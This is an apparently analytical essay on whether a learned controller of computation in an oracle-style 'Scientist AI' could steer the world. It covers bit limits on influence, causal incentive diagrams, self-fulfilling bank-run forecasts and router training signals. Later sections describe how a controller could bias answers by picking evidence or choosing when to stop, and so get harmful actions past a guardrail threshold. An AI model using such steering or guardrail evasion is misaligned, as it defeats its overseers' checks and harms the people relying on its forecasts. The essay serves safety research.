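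Bengio and colleagues also identify questions that have no single correct answer. A conditional probability is the probability that both statements are true divided by the probability that the condition is true. If the condition is impossible, this ratio is 0/0. For example, no whole number is both even and odd, so the probability that a number exceeds ten, given that it is both, is 0/0. Every answer to such a question satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden process could choose among the answers to influence the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep inconsistent questions away from the system.

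Premise 4 rests on a contrast with reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises reward changes the real world to get more of it, while their system changes only its own parameters, to fit a fixed dataset. They come closest to discussing a controller of computation in an aside in the same passage, where they say developers could use reinforcement learning to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network trains. Even then, they write, the environment would remain "static and confined to the computer", and this would avoid agency in the real world.

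"Confined to the computer" describes where the learner's actions take effect, which is the subject of premises 1 and 2. "Static" is relevant to premise 4, because a tuner scored on a fixed dataset gets the same score whatever happens outside the computer. If the developers instead scored it on customers' ratings of the finished product, premise 4 would fail because the reward would depend on events outside the computer, even though the tuner would still only choose settings inside it.

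Bengio and colleagues do not treat confinement as sufficient either. They consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning inside a simulation, which might learn to tamper with its reward without ever acting in the real world. They say their system differs because it considers many hypotheses, keeps no memory between queries and answers all kinds of questions, not only how to reach a goal. They accept that some of the danger could return if users ask it for action plans.

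### Means, motive and size

"Cannot pursue goals" can mean three different things. It can mean that a controller has no affordances, so it cannot affect the world even if it is intelligent and strongly goal-directed. It can mean that the controller has vast affordances but no goals, so it has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Fornasiere and colleagues distinguish these two cases. It can also mean that the controller has some influence, but only up to a limit that an engineer can calculate.

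| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The controller lacks the means to steer the world | 1, 2 and 3 | Whether it has goals |
| The controller lacks the motive | 4, plus the assumption that goals do not form unless training rewards them | What it could do if it had a goal |
| The controller's influence is limited in size | 1 and 2, plus an output of limited length | What it would use the influence for, and how much harm could follow |

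If the controller lacks the means, it is harmless no matter how badly its training went. Suppose training has given a forecasting system's controller the goal of getting a new drug approved. If none of its selections can alter the forecast, the goal has no effect on the committee that decides. But the controller still has the goal, and could become dangerous as soon as an engineer connected it to something new. A lack of motive would persist after that change, because it does not depend on what the controller is connected to.

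A critic has to show that a controller could have both the means and the motive to steer, since it will not steer without both. Showing that forecasts leave room for steering refutes premise 3, but does not explain why a controller would use that room. This makes the argument sturdier than most arguments with four premises. However, premises 3 and 4 can fail together. When a forecast can make itself come true, more than one answer may be correct, which undermines premise 3. If records of what happened next then feed into the controller's reward, premise 4 fails too, again because people acted on the forecast.

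Earlier work on Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, produced two designs that reduce the risk of manipulation. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such a system, describes both. A counterfactual Oracle is rewarded only when no human sees its answer, so it has no motive to manipulate readers. A low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a fairly short list, which leaves it little scope for manipulation. The post announcing the formal work, *oracle paper*, describes this design as "limited by the quantity of information it can transmit".

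### Counting the bits

Information can be measured in bits, and *b* bits are enough to distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, applies when one thing affects another only through a third, as when the controller's selections affect the world only through the system's output. In that case, events in the world can carry no more information about the selections than the output does. If premises 1 and 2 hold and the output is *B* bits long, the controller can therefore convey at most *B* bits per query, regardless of its intelligence, its goals or the number of computations it can choose from.

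In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the Scientist AI's released output precisely enough to apply the limit. The output is either a *B*-bit number strictly between 0 and 1 or a symbol meaning that the system gives no prediction. They don't specify *B*. If *B* is 8, the possible numbers run from 1/256 to 255/256, and the no-prediction symbol brings the total to 256 possible outputs, so each output can convey at most 8 bits. Over 1,000 queries, the controller can convey at most 8,000 bits, as much as 1,000 characters of text stored at 8 bits each.

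The controller would find it hard to use all of this for a single purpose, because it would have to coordinate its selections across a thousand separate queries, and the design gives the system no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a hidden agent might partly get around this by working out its situation from the wording of the question.

Sometimes the controller's own options set a tighter limit than the output does. Suppose BELT can stop a language model at any of 20 points or let it finish. That gives it 21 options, so it can convey at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits per question, even if the answer is a thousand words long. The Explainer writes sentences, so its options are practically unlimited and only the output limits it.

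A written explanation therefore raises the limit greatly. If the system returns the Explainer's statements along with the probability, and the statements total 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The limit rises from 8 bits per query to about 3,130. Readable text carries much less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but still far more than 8 bits. Premise 3 also gives less protection here, because many different sets of true statements could accompany the probability, even though the question and the data may fix the probability itself.

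### How much freedom accuracy leaves

Premise 3 conflicts with the reason for having a controller, since a computation can improve an answer only by changing it. If the question and the data really fixed the output, a controller could save time but never improve accuracy. (Even a controller that only saves time has to avoid stopping so early that the answer suffers, which means it has the option of stopping too early.)

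The premise is more plausible if it claims only that the output stays close to the correct probability, whatever the controller selects. If the output is always within 0.05 of that probability, it can be any of about 26 of the 8-bit numbers, so the controller can convey at most 4.7 bits per query, leaving abstentions aside. If the output is always within 0.01, five or six numbers remain and the limit is about 2.5 bits. Greater accuracy reduces the controller's influence slowly, since a fivefold improvement removes only a little over two bits. To remove all of the controller's influence on the number, the system would have to be accurate to the last digit it releases.

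The designers do not require the generator, the component most like a controller, to be neutral, because the estimator checks its work. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier uses advice from a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. The designers therefore rely more on the generator lacking the means to pursue goals than on it lacking a motive.

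A proof verifier can reject any argument that contains a false step. An estimator can give every proposed statement an accurate probability without checking that the statements are a fair selection, so the comparison between the two is reassuring only if the estimator checks that too.

### What information buys in control

Limiting a controller's information also limits its control to some extent. Touchette and Lloyd proved a theorem connecting the two in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measure control by how many bits it removes from a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about the system's state. A thermostat, for example, turns a room that could be at almost any temperature into one that is almost certainly near 20 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd regard the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control, but not as all that control involves.

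The theorem compares closed-loop control, which observes the system before acting on it, with open-loop control, which does not:

*entropy removed by closed-loop control ≤ the most that open-loop control can remove + information gathered by observing*

Each bit of observation therefore adds at most one bit of control. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a single binary digit that a controller can either leave alone or flip. A lamp with a push switch works the same way. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and pressing the switch without looking does not reduce it. A controller that looks first can press the switch only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off. The controller has then gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up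 off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

Controllers do not always remove as much entropy as their information allows. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* analyses a controller that tries to cancel a random displacement using a noisy measurement. If the noise is as large as the displacement, the measurement provides half a bit of information about the displacement. A controller that corrects for the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the displacement with an equal amount of noise. If it corrects for half the reading, it removes half a bit.

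An AI system's released output serves as the control signal. An output of *B* bits can carry at most *B* bits of information about the state of the world, so observing the world adds at most *B* bits of control per query.

This limit is most restrictive when the controller must stabilize an unstable process. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically. When it does, uncertainty about its value grows at every step, and a controller that can make only small adjustments must gather at least as many bits of information per step as the chaos adds in uncertainty. In one of their simulations, a controller held the value near a target from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as they switched it off. By the same reasoning, a controller with 8 bits per query could not precisely control a process that generated 20 bits of new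 uncertainty between queries, unless whoever acted on its output also helped control the process.

The original theorem covers a single act of control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for repeated acts, stated in terms of physical entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to the broader class of convex costs.

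### Few bits can carry high stakes

The theorem limits only the control that comes from observation. Open-loop control can remove a lot of entropy without any information. As Touchette and Lloyd point out, an action can turn both 0 and 1 into 0 without anyone knowing the starting value. In the lamp example, this would be a button that switches the lamp off whatever its state. A similar button on a national power grid could black out a country, and pressing it would require no more information, because the size of the effect depends on what engineers have connected to the button.

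A controller limited to *b* bits can select among only 2ᵇ outcomes, but the limit does not restrict how much those outcomes differ. Suppose a water company shuts off the supply to a city of a million people whenever an AI system puts the probability of contamination at 0.5 or more. With 8-bit outputs, 128/256 closes the valves and 127/256 leaves them open. If the correct probability is close to one half, a controller that can move the output by a single step decides whether the city has water. That choice takes 1 bit, and the shift of 1/256 is much smaller than the errors expected from a real forecasting system.

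One of the main intended uses of the Scientist AI works in the same way. As a guardrail for an AI agent, it estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the scaffold compares the estimate with a threshold to allow or block the action. Each decision conveys a single bit, but the action could be running thousands of lines of code that the agent has written. A controller inside the guardrail could let that code run without conveying any of it.

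Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 safety argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. Such harms require either many errors or very large ones. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one in a hundred Predictors with similar training scores would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give these numbers only to convey the scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. In the water company's case, a single error is enough, so the same calculation gives one in a hundred.

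A limit in bits protects more against elaborate plans, which require many particular outputs in a particular order. But 8,000 bits would be enough to beat a strong opponent at Go about twelve times, since one win takes about 664 bits on the measure of agency that Bengio proposed in 2025. Someone would still have to read the moves out of the system's numbers and play them.

The stakes can therefore be high only if people or machines are set up to act on the output. A controller that outputs a few bits per query would struggle to set this up itself, but it may not need to, because people do so for systems they have come to trust. As a forecasting system proves more reliable, people are likely to base more decisions on it, even though its output stays the same length.

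For the same reason, restricting a low-bandwidth Oracle to a short list of answers makes it safe only if every answer on the list is safe. People can check a short list, and they could also check the 256 possible outputs of a single Scientist AI query by working out what each would cause. But 1,000 queries have 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of outputs, far too many to check. Safety then has to come from limiting what people and machines do in response.

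### Where each objection applies

Engineers can mostly settle premise 1 by inspecting the system. It holds for BELT and fails for a controller that can also send requests to outside tools. It is less certain for the Explainer, because the Explainer's proposals during training influence what the Predictor learns.

Objections based on running time and computing power challenge premise 2, since a system can occupy machines, use electricity and keep people waiting without putting anything in its output. They also weaken the limit in bits, which measures an answer's content but not when it arrives.

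Objections to premise 3 concern approximation error, the selective use of true statements, and predictions that help bring about what they predict. Premise 4 fails if the controller's reward depends, even indirectly, on what happened after the system gave its answers.

One can accept premise 4 but deny that it rules out a motive. Training can produce tendencies that it never rewarded, and a goal in the world might be one of them. This objection is to an assumption missing from the numbered list, that goals form only when training rewards them.

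Because a few bits can decide something important, a small flow of information doesn't guarantee that any harm will be small. This refutes none of the four premises. But the premises also don't cover the complete system, which may pursue goals that its controller lacks, as the chess player built on a move-grading classifier does.

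## Whether the controller's reward depends on events outside

Premise 4 of the argument holds that training never rewards the controller for effects outside the system. An engineer can test this by tracing where the training score comes from, without examining the controller's internals. Training gives the controller no incentive to act on the outside world if its effects there cannot change its score. But if any of those effects can change the score, the controller may learn to exploit them, even when its only choice is how long to think.

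### From choice to score

A causal influence diagram maps the causes and effects that link a decision, the reward and any other variables that matter, such as a customer's opinions or a share price. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to define a control incentive precisely. They imagine that a system could choose its influence on one variable separately from all its other effects. If that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has a control incentive over the variable. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Their paper absorbed an earlier one, *The Incentives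 that Shape Behaviour* (2020).

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the program can increase its reward by changing those opinions. It might show posts that stir strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model, based on the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions earns nothing. This works only if the model describes the original user. If the model also reflects the effects of earlier posts, the program can again increase its reward by changing the user's opinions.

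The theorem rules out an incentive when the chain is missing, whatever the numbers. When the chain is present, the incentive may be strong, weak or zero, and the diagram does not show which. A system can change a variable every time it acts without having any incentive to do so, if the change makes no difference to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the same graphical conditions apply to intention. An agent that maximises its reward intends an outcome as a means only if the outcome helps to produce the reward.

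Suppose a system forecasts whether banks will fail, and its controller chooses how long the system deliberates. Developers score the forecasts against a file of banks whose fate was settled before training began. The controller's choice affects the forecast, and the score depends on the forecast and the file. If the system also publishes its forecasts, they can affect depositors, who can affect the bank, but these effects can't change the score because nothing that happens to the bank can alter the file.

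Suppose instead that the developers score each published forecast against what happens to the bank next. This adds one causal link, from the bank's fate to the score. The controller's choice can now affect the score through the forecast, the depositors and the bank. The controller's options stay the same.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a system publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, the bank has a 0.2 chance of failing. A forecast above 0.5 alarms depositors, who rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 0.95. The forecasts 0.2 and 0.95 are then both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once people have read it.

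The forecast of 0.95 scores better than the forecast of 0.2. Its log loss, the usual logarithmic penalty, averages about 0.20 rather than 0.50, because disaster is nearly certain after the higher forecast, while survival after the lower one is less certain and so harder to predict. If developers score the system on what happens after publication, training therefore favours the forecast that causes the run.

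A controller that learns when to stop thinking has the same preference. Suppose the system's first estimate for the bank is 0.7, and longer deliberation would lower it to 0.2. The controller can only stop or continue. Its expected log loss, before any penalty for computing, is as follows.

| What developers score the forecast against | Stop early and publish 0.7 | Continue and publish 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
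| A fixed record, in which one similar bank in five failed | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| What the bank does after publication | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the reward depends on a fixed record, continuing is better as long as the penalty for the extra computation is less than 0.53. If it depends on later outcomes, stopping early is better even with no penalty, because the hasty forecast of 0.7 causes the run that makes it fairly accurate.

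The controller can learn to stop early on questions of this kind without representing banks or depositors, as long as stopping early is correlated with better scores. Yet the controller and its training together meet the causal test for pursuing an outcome in the world, because if depositors stopped reading the forecasts, retraining would produce a controller that stops later.

The preference also depends on which estimates the controller can reach. If the first impression were 0.6, publishing it would still cause the run, but the expected loss would be 0.53, slightly higher than if the controller continued. The controller would then stop early only if the computing time saved were worth more than 0.03.

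Scoring on the fixed record removes the preference because no publication can change the one-in-five failure rate in the file. But the system also learns nothing about its own influence from its score. In this example the forecast of 0.2 happens to remain accurate after publication. If any publicity raised the risk to 0.3, the system would keep publishing 0.2 and be wrong.

### Accuracy under influence

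The bank example is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the chance of what it predicts. Developers normally train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its actual estimate. That guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* and prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not self-consistent. A forecaster may therefore give a false forecast instead of choosing the more convenient of two true ones, because a false forecast can score better than any true one.

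Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 0.2 plus half of whatever forecast the system publishes. Only a forecast of 0.4 would be accurate after publication. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for publishing a forecast *p* is 0.2 + 0.1*p*, which is lowest when *p* is zero. The system therefore does best by forecasting no chance of failure, even though the bank would then have a 0.2 chance of failing. Publishing the accurate forecast of 0.4 would raise the expected penalty from 0.20 to 0.24. In this case, the incentive to publish an inaccurate forecast happens to make the bank safer.

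Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank run of their own, in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* and the actual probability of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under log loss, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected loss of 0.33, but a forecast of about 0.97 has the lowest expected loss, 0.25. That forecast raises the probability of a run to 0.94, so the newspaper's AI would make a run very likely and still overstate its probability.

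Oesterheld and colleagues simulated a toy setting with a scoring rule based on squared error and found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They also found that, if there is a limit to how strongly forecasts influence events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to self-consistency for yes-or-no questions, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Even a rule that guaranteed perfect self-consistency would not settle the choice between 0.2 and 0.95, since both are honest.

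*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to take that choice away from the predictor. It cites 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately by Simon, that a public prediction can still come true after it is announced. Often several predictions can, and a predictor scored on what happens can pick whichever lowers its loss. The proposed system would instead use a fixed rule to construct a set of values, and one version of the rule treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly. If forecasts don't influence the outcome, the set shrinks to the ordinary single estimate. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the set, but the choice is no longer an unnoticed effect of the scoring rule.

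### Incentives that training hides

Even when a learner's choices can affect its score through outside events, it won't necessarily exploit that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), an early paper on the problem, calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Developers want it to learn more about users, but they want the incentive to make users more predictable to stay hidden.

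The paper warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal a previously hidden incentive. Ordinary tuning could do this to a controller of computation. Suppose a stopping controller updates after each forecast, using only the loss on that forecast, and that stopping early makes today's forecast a little worse but unsettles the market and so makes next month's failures easier to predict. The update never credits today's choice with next month's gain, so the controller learns to keep computing.

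The developers then add an outer loop that runs 20 copies of the controller with different settings, compares their average losses after three months, and keeps the best. A copy that tends to stop early now gets credit for the more predictable market that results. The daily updates still reward the same thing, but the outer loop favours a controller that shifts its own data. Developers would have little reason to see this as a change of objective, since people often tune settings such as stopping thresholds and penalties for computing in this way.

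The example assumes that the copies do not share a market. If all 20 forecast the same banks, every copy benefits when one unsettles depositors, so that copy gains no advantage in the comparison. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on details like this, which is why the 2020 paper recommends managing incentives directly. If developers remove the incentive, they do not have to foresee each strategy it might encourage.

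### The signals that trained the GPT-5 router

Routers in chat products control computation, and companies have trained them on live use. In 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to *Introducing GPT-5* and the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI trained the router continuously on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

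The router only chose which network would do the computing, but two of these three signals depended on what a person did after reading the answer. There was therefore a causal path from the router's choice, through the answer and the user, to the training signal, so premise 4 fails for such a controller. The third signal, correctness, need not involve such a path if the developers check answers against a fixed key.

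A user might ask about a worrying symptom. The fast model gives a brief, soothing reply and the user moves on, while the reasoning model gives a careful reply that leaves the user uneasy and inclined to try another model. A router that learns from switching would send such questions to the fast model, and more users would be falsely reassured. The diagram permits this, but OpenAI's description of the signals is no evidence that it occurred. Systems rewarded for human approval raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The router also could not do anything very elaborate, because a choice between two models conveys at most one bit per message.

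OpenAI has since changed the arrangement several times. At launch, it planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheap Go plan to the reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. By June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the default option as a "single auto-switching system", and users could turn the switching off.

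By late November 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers chose the level of thinking themselves on the ChatGPT website, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers kept a setting that lets the system add thinking automatically. The page does not give the signals used to train that automatic choice, so the 2025 description may not apply to it.

Automatic model selection has spread to agents. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported in November that OpenAI's Dots agents would pick a model for each task and could combine several on one task. If OpenAI trains that selection on whether tasks succeed, the selector's score will depend on outside events whenever a task is carried out in the world.

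### Keeping outcomes out of training

In their July 2026 paper, the Scientist AI's designers, Bengio and colleagues, forbid any part of training from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers (Requirement 3.36). The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version of the network (checkpoint) to keep. It applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences, so developers may not reward the Predictor for good outcomes either. The scaffold and its guardrail, which are outside the Predictor's training, are meant to prevent harm.

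This rule is stricter than a requirement to score candidates on old data. It would also forbid a developer from taking a fixed record, simulating how the public would react to each candidate's forecasts, and keeping the candidate with the happiest simulated public, even though no real outcome would enter the process.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Under Requirement 3.28, it must treat a released answer as an intervention, meaning an event set from outside. Observing that a trusted system published 0.95 for a bank is evidence that the bank was already weak. If someone instead sets the published number to 0.95, that is no evidence about the bank's past, though it still affects what depositors do next. The Predictor has to answer questions about what happens when the number is set in this way. No training signal may pass back to it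 through the released answer. To teach the distinction between observing and setting, Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small artificial situations in which predictions influence events and adding the results to the data.

For the bank, such a Predictor would forecast a 0.2 chance of failure if 0.2 is published and a 0.95 chance if 0.95 is published. The scaffold then chooses between these two self-consistent forecasts using written criteria that people can audit, and its developers can program it to prefer the safer one. Someone's preference still determines whether the bank survives, but that preference is now set in readable code instead of by a scoring rule that gives better scores on easier questions.

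Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank with a forecast above 0.5, which cuts its risk of failure to 0.1, and that other banks fail with probability 0.7. Any forecast above 0.5 is then too high because it triggers a rescue, and any other forecast is too low because the bank isn't rescued. In such cases the designers let the scaffold release a forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch, which in this example is 0.5, or 0.2 below the actual risk.

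### The mathematical version of consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. They consider relabelling possible futures in ways that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin not yet tossed. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats any Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. Rewarding the Predictor for bringing about heads would break this symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues argue that any objective that rewards preferred futures breaks it too.

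In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range makes itself accurate, so requiring accuracy does not prevent steering. But the left and right halves of the line are mirror images, so an invariant Predictor that gives a rightward move probability 0.75 when the marker is at −3 must give a rightward move probability 0.25 when the marker is at 3.

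Such a Predictor cannot drive the marker to +5 from every point on the line, because it would have to push right at both −3 and 3. It can still drive the marker to 0, because mirroring the line about 0 leaves 0 in place. In a second version, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting position. All positions are then interchangeable, so the Predictor cannot drive the marker toward any particular one.

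The protection therefore extends only as far as the problem's symmetries. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, usually have different starting probabilities and different effects on everything else, so the formal property may place little restriction on forecasts about them. Protection would then come mostly from the plain ban on consequence-based signals. Bengio and colleagues accept that formal invariance is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to the ban for future work.

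They also require less of the finished network than of its training. A half-trained Predictor makes lopsided errors that break the symmetry by accident, so the requirement is only that training not favor one lopsided error over its counterpart. Their theorem on dangerous Predictors separately addresses whether accidental errors could add up to something dangerous.

### Applying the rules to a controller

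These requirements concern the Predictor, but on a natural reading they also apply to an Explainer acting as the controller, because in the paper's notation the Predictor's output includes answers it reaches with the Explainer's help. Developers who kept one Explainer over another because of what its answers did in the world would then be selecting a Predictor by consequences, which breaks the rule. The requirements less clearly cover a separate stopping controller in the scaffold.

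The clearest guidance for controllers is the rule in Appendix C.1 that a learned selector of tool calls should count only better prediction as success. The appendix also says that a call is permissible only when it reduces error on the current query, and that the Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on.

This gives the selector the right kind of goal, but the influence diagram shows that its reward can still depend on how it affects the outside world. When a selector queries a live service, its choice affects the outside server, which affects the returned document and, in turn, the quality of the answer. Even though the score measures only accuracy, a selector could learn, for instance, to post a question on a forum because experts tend to reply with useful material. This would be a mild way of acting on the world to improve a prediction. Training the selector on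 a stored copy of the service would prevent this, since no query could then change what the service holds.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that does maximise a reward, but works in a box. Its choices may still influence the outside world, but its reward is settled before any of those effects can return. For this to work, anything that leaves the box must end the period in which the agent earns reward. The agent must also care only about the present period, because effects that return later would matter to an agent that counted later rewards.

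A forecasting company could use this idea by fixing the controller's score before publishing anything. The score would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the eventual outcome, such as a panel of analysts working inside the box. But the analysts would then be part of the causal chain from the controller's outputs to its score, so the controller could gain by influencing them. Scoring against a fixed record avoids this problem, but such a record contains no judgements on questions that nobody has answered yet.

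### Retraining, checkpoints and customers

Most developers train a system more than once. In the Scientist AI design, the consequences of deployed answers may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The current run gives the Predictor no credit for those consequences, so training does not reward it for shaping its successor's data. Over many runs, outside events still affect what the system becomes.

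In the bank example, plain retraining can make runs permanent without selecting for them. Suppose a system that ignores its own influence publishes 0.6. This causes runs, and 95% of such banks fail. The next version, trained on that data, publishes 0.95, and so do later versions. If the system had started at 0.4, the next version would have learned 0.2 and stayed there. Each retraining only fits the latest data, so the result depends on the starting forecast, not on runs being more predictable. This fits Oesterheld and colleagues' finding that repeated retraining leads to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. A Predictor that treats its answers as interventions could break the cycle of runs, because it could learn from the same history that the forecasts were causing them.

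Choosing among finished versions is more dangerous. Suppose one version publishes 0.2 and another publishes 0.95, and the developers release each to a separate market of 50 similar banks, then keep the one with the lower log loss. The 0.95 version, which causes runs, has an average loss of 0.20, against 0.50 for the other. The developers would therefore almost always keep it, even if both versions had learned only from fixed data. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this and require developers to choose checkpoints using only measurements from the fixed dataset.

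Commercial decisions are harder to bring under such a rule. A company can train five controllers strictly on old records, offer each to customers and keep the one that sells best. The training would satisfy the rule, but outside effects would still determine which controller stays in use. Costs can have the same influence. According to Gizmodo's headline, OpenAI ended automatic switching for ChatGPT's free users to save money, a reason unrelated to the quality of the router's choices.

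Selection of this kind conveys little information. Keeping the best of eight versions supplies at most 3 bits, so 20 such decisions supply at most 60, while a training run can draw on millions of scored examples. Selection by sales figures alone is therefore unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy from nothing. But it can favour a simple tendency that already exists, such as stopping early on alarming news, because choosing between a controller that has the tendency and one that lacks it takes only one bit.

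Competition between companies could strengthen the effect. A forecaster whose warnings cause bank runs would have a better published record, which would attract more readers and make its next warning more powerful. Customers could guard against this by comparing companies only on sealed forecasts, which nobody reads until the outcome is known. If the bank's risk without a published warning is 0.2, a sealed forecast of 0.95 has an expected loss of 2.41, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 0.2.

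## Influence through answers that people act on

A controller can change an answer without adding any false statements, by evaluating only some of the relevant evidence. Under premise 3 of the argument, a controller has no such freedom, because the question and the data fix the output. People act on the answers they receive, so any freedom a controller has over an answer gives it some influence over what they do.

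### How true statements can add up to a wrong answer

Suppose a system must estimate the probability that a new drug is safe from ten trial results. Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The system starts at 0, which is an even chance. Five results add 0.5 each and the other five subtract 0.5 each, so the total is 0 and the answer based on all ten results is 50%.

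If the system has time for only five results and the controller picks the five favourable ones, the total is +2.5, which means odds of about 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. Picking the five unfavourable results would give 8%. In both cases every result is genuine, and the system weighs and adds them correctly. An expert who had seen only the five favourable results, and had no reason to think anyone had picked them, should also say 92%.

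To pick results in this way, a controller needs some hint of which way each one points before the system evaluates it. The titles of the trial reports might be enough. Without any hint, a controller can still shift the answer by choosing when to stop, which requires only the two options that BELT has, stop and continue. Suppose the system evaluates the ten results in random order while the controller monitors the running total. The total reaches +0.5 in 83% of the possible orders and +1 in 48% of them. Stopping at those points produces a published answer of 62% or 73%, respectively, on a question whose full answer is 50%.

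Choosing when to stop gives a controller less influence than picking does, because a system that updates correctly cannot expect its probability to rise on average, whatever rule decides when it stops. A controller with no advance hints can therefore raise the probability from 50% to 92% on at most 54% of questions (0.5 divided by 0.92), and only if the probability on the rest ends up near zero.

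This limit offers little protection when a decision depends on a low threshold. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm of 10% or more, and the estimate for a certain kind of action starts at 15%. Without further computation, the guardrail would block all of these actions. If suitable computations are available, a controller that stops at the right moment could bring the estimate just below 10% for up to 94% of them. The estimates would still be calibrated, so about one in ten of the approved actions would cause harm.

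### What corrects a biased selection

Random selection removes the bias. If the controller picks five of the ten results at random, all five are favourable in only about one of every 252 selections, and the average answer over many selections is 50%. Averaging does not remove the bias if the selections themselves are biased. If the controller picks the same five favourable results in each of a thousand rounds, the answer is 92% every time, and so is the average.

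Averaging also makes answers too cautious when the evidence points one way. If eight of the ten results were favourable, the full answer would be 95%, but the average over random selections of five would be 80%, because each selection leaves out half the evidence. Averaging the log-odds instead, and doubling the result to allow for the missing half, gives 95%.

Another fix is to correct for how the controller selected results. Suppose it evaluates each favourable result with probability 0.8 and each unfavourable one with probability 0.2. The uncorrected total averages +1.5, which corresponds to 82%. If the system divides each result's weight by its chance of selection, a favourable result counts for +0.625 and an unfavourable one for −2.5, and the total averages 0 again. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to groups that seldom answer surveys. The method fails if the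 controller never evaluates some results, because no weight can correct for a zero chance of selection.

Even then, knowing the controller's rule helps. Suppose the estimator takes into account that the controller shows five favourable results whenever at least five exist. If each result independently has a 62% chance of pointing the right way, at least five will be favourable 87% of the time when the drug is safe and 31% when it is not. The odds are then about 2.8 to 1, so the estimate falls from 92% to 74%. The system has to evaluate the five missing results to bring the estimate down to 50%.

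Checking each statement separately corrects nothing. All five favourable results would pass, because all five are true.

### Oracles and the people who consult them

Researchers disagreed about whether an oracle is safer than a system that acts long before the Scientist AI was proposed. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke pointed out in 2017 that an oracle can count as an agent because its answers inform people's actions. The Scientist AI's designers conceded this in 2025. They added that an oracle rewarded for long-term accuracy might earn more reward by making the world more predictable, and that an oracle's influence would be worrying if the oracle had any goals in the world.

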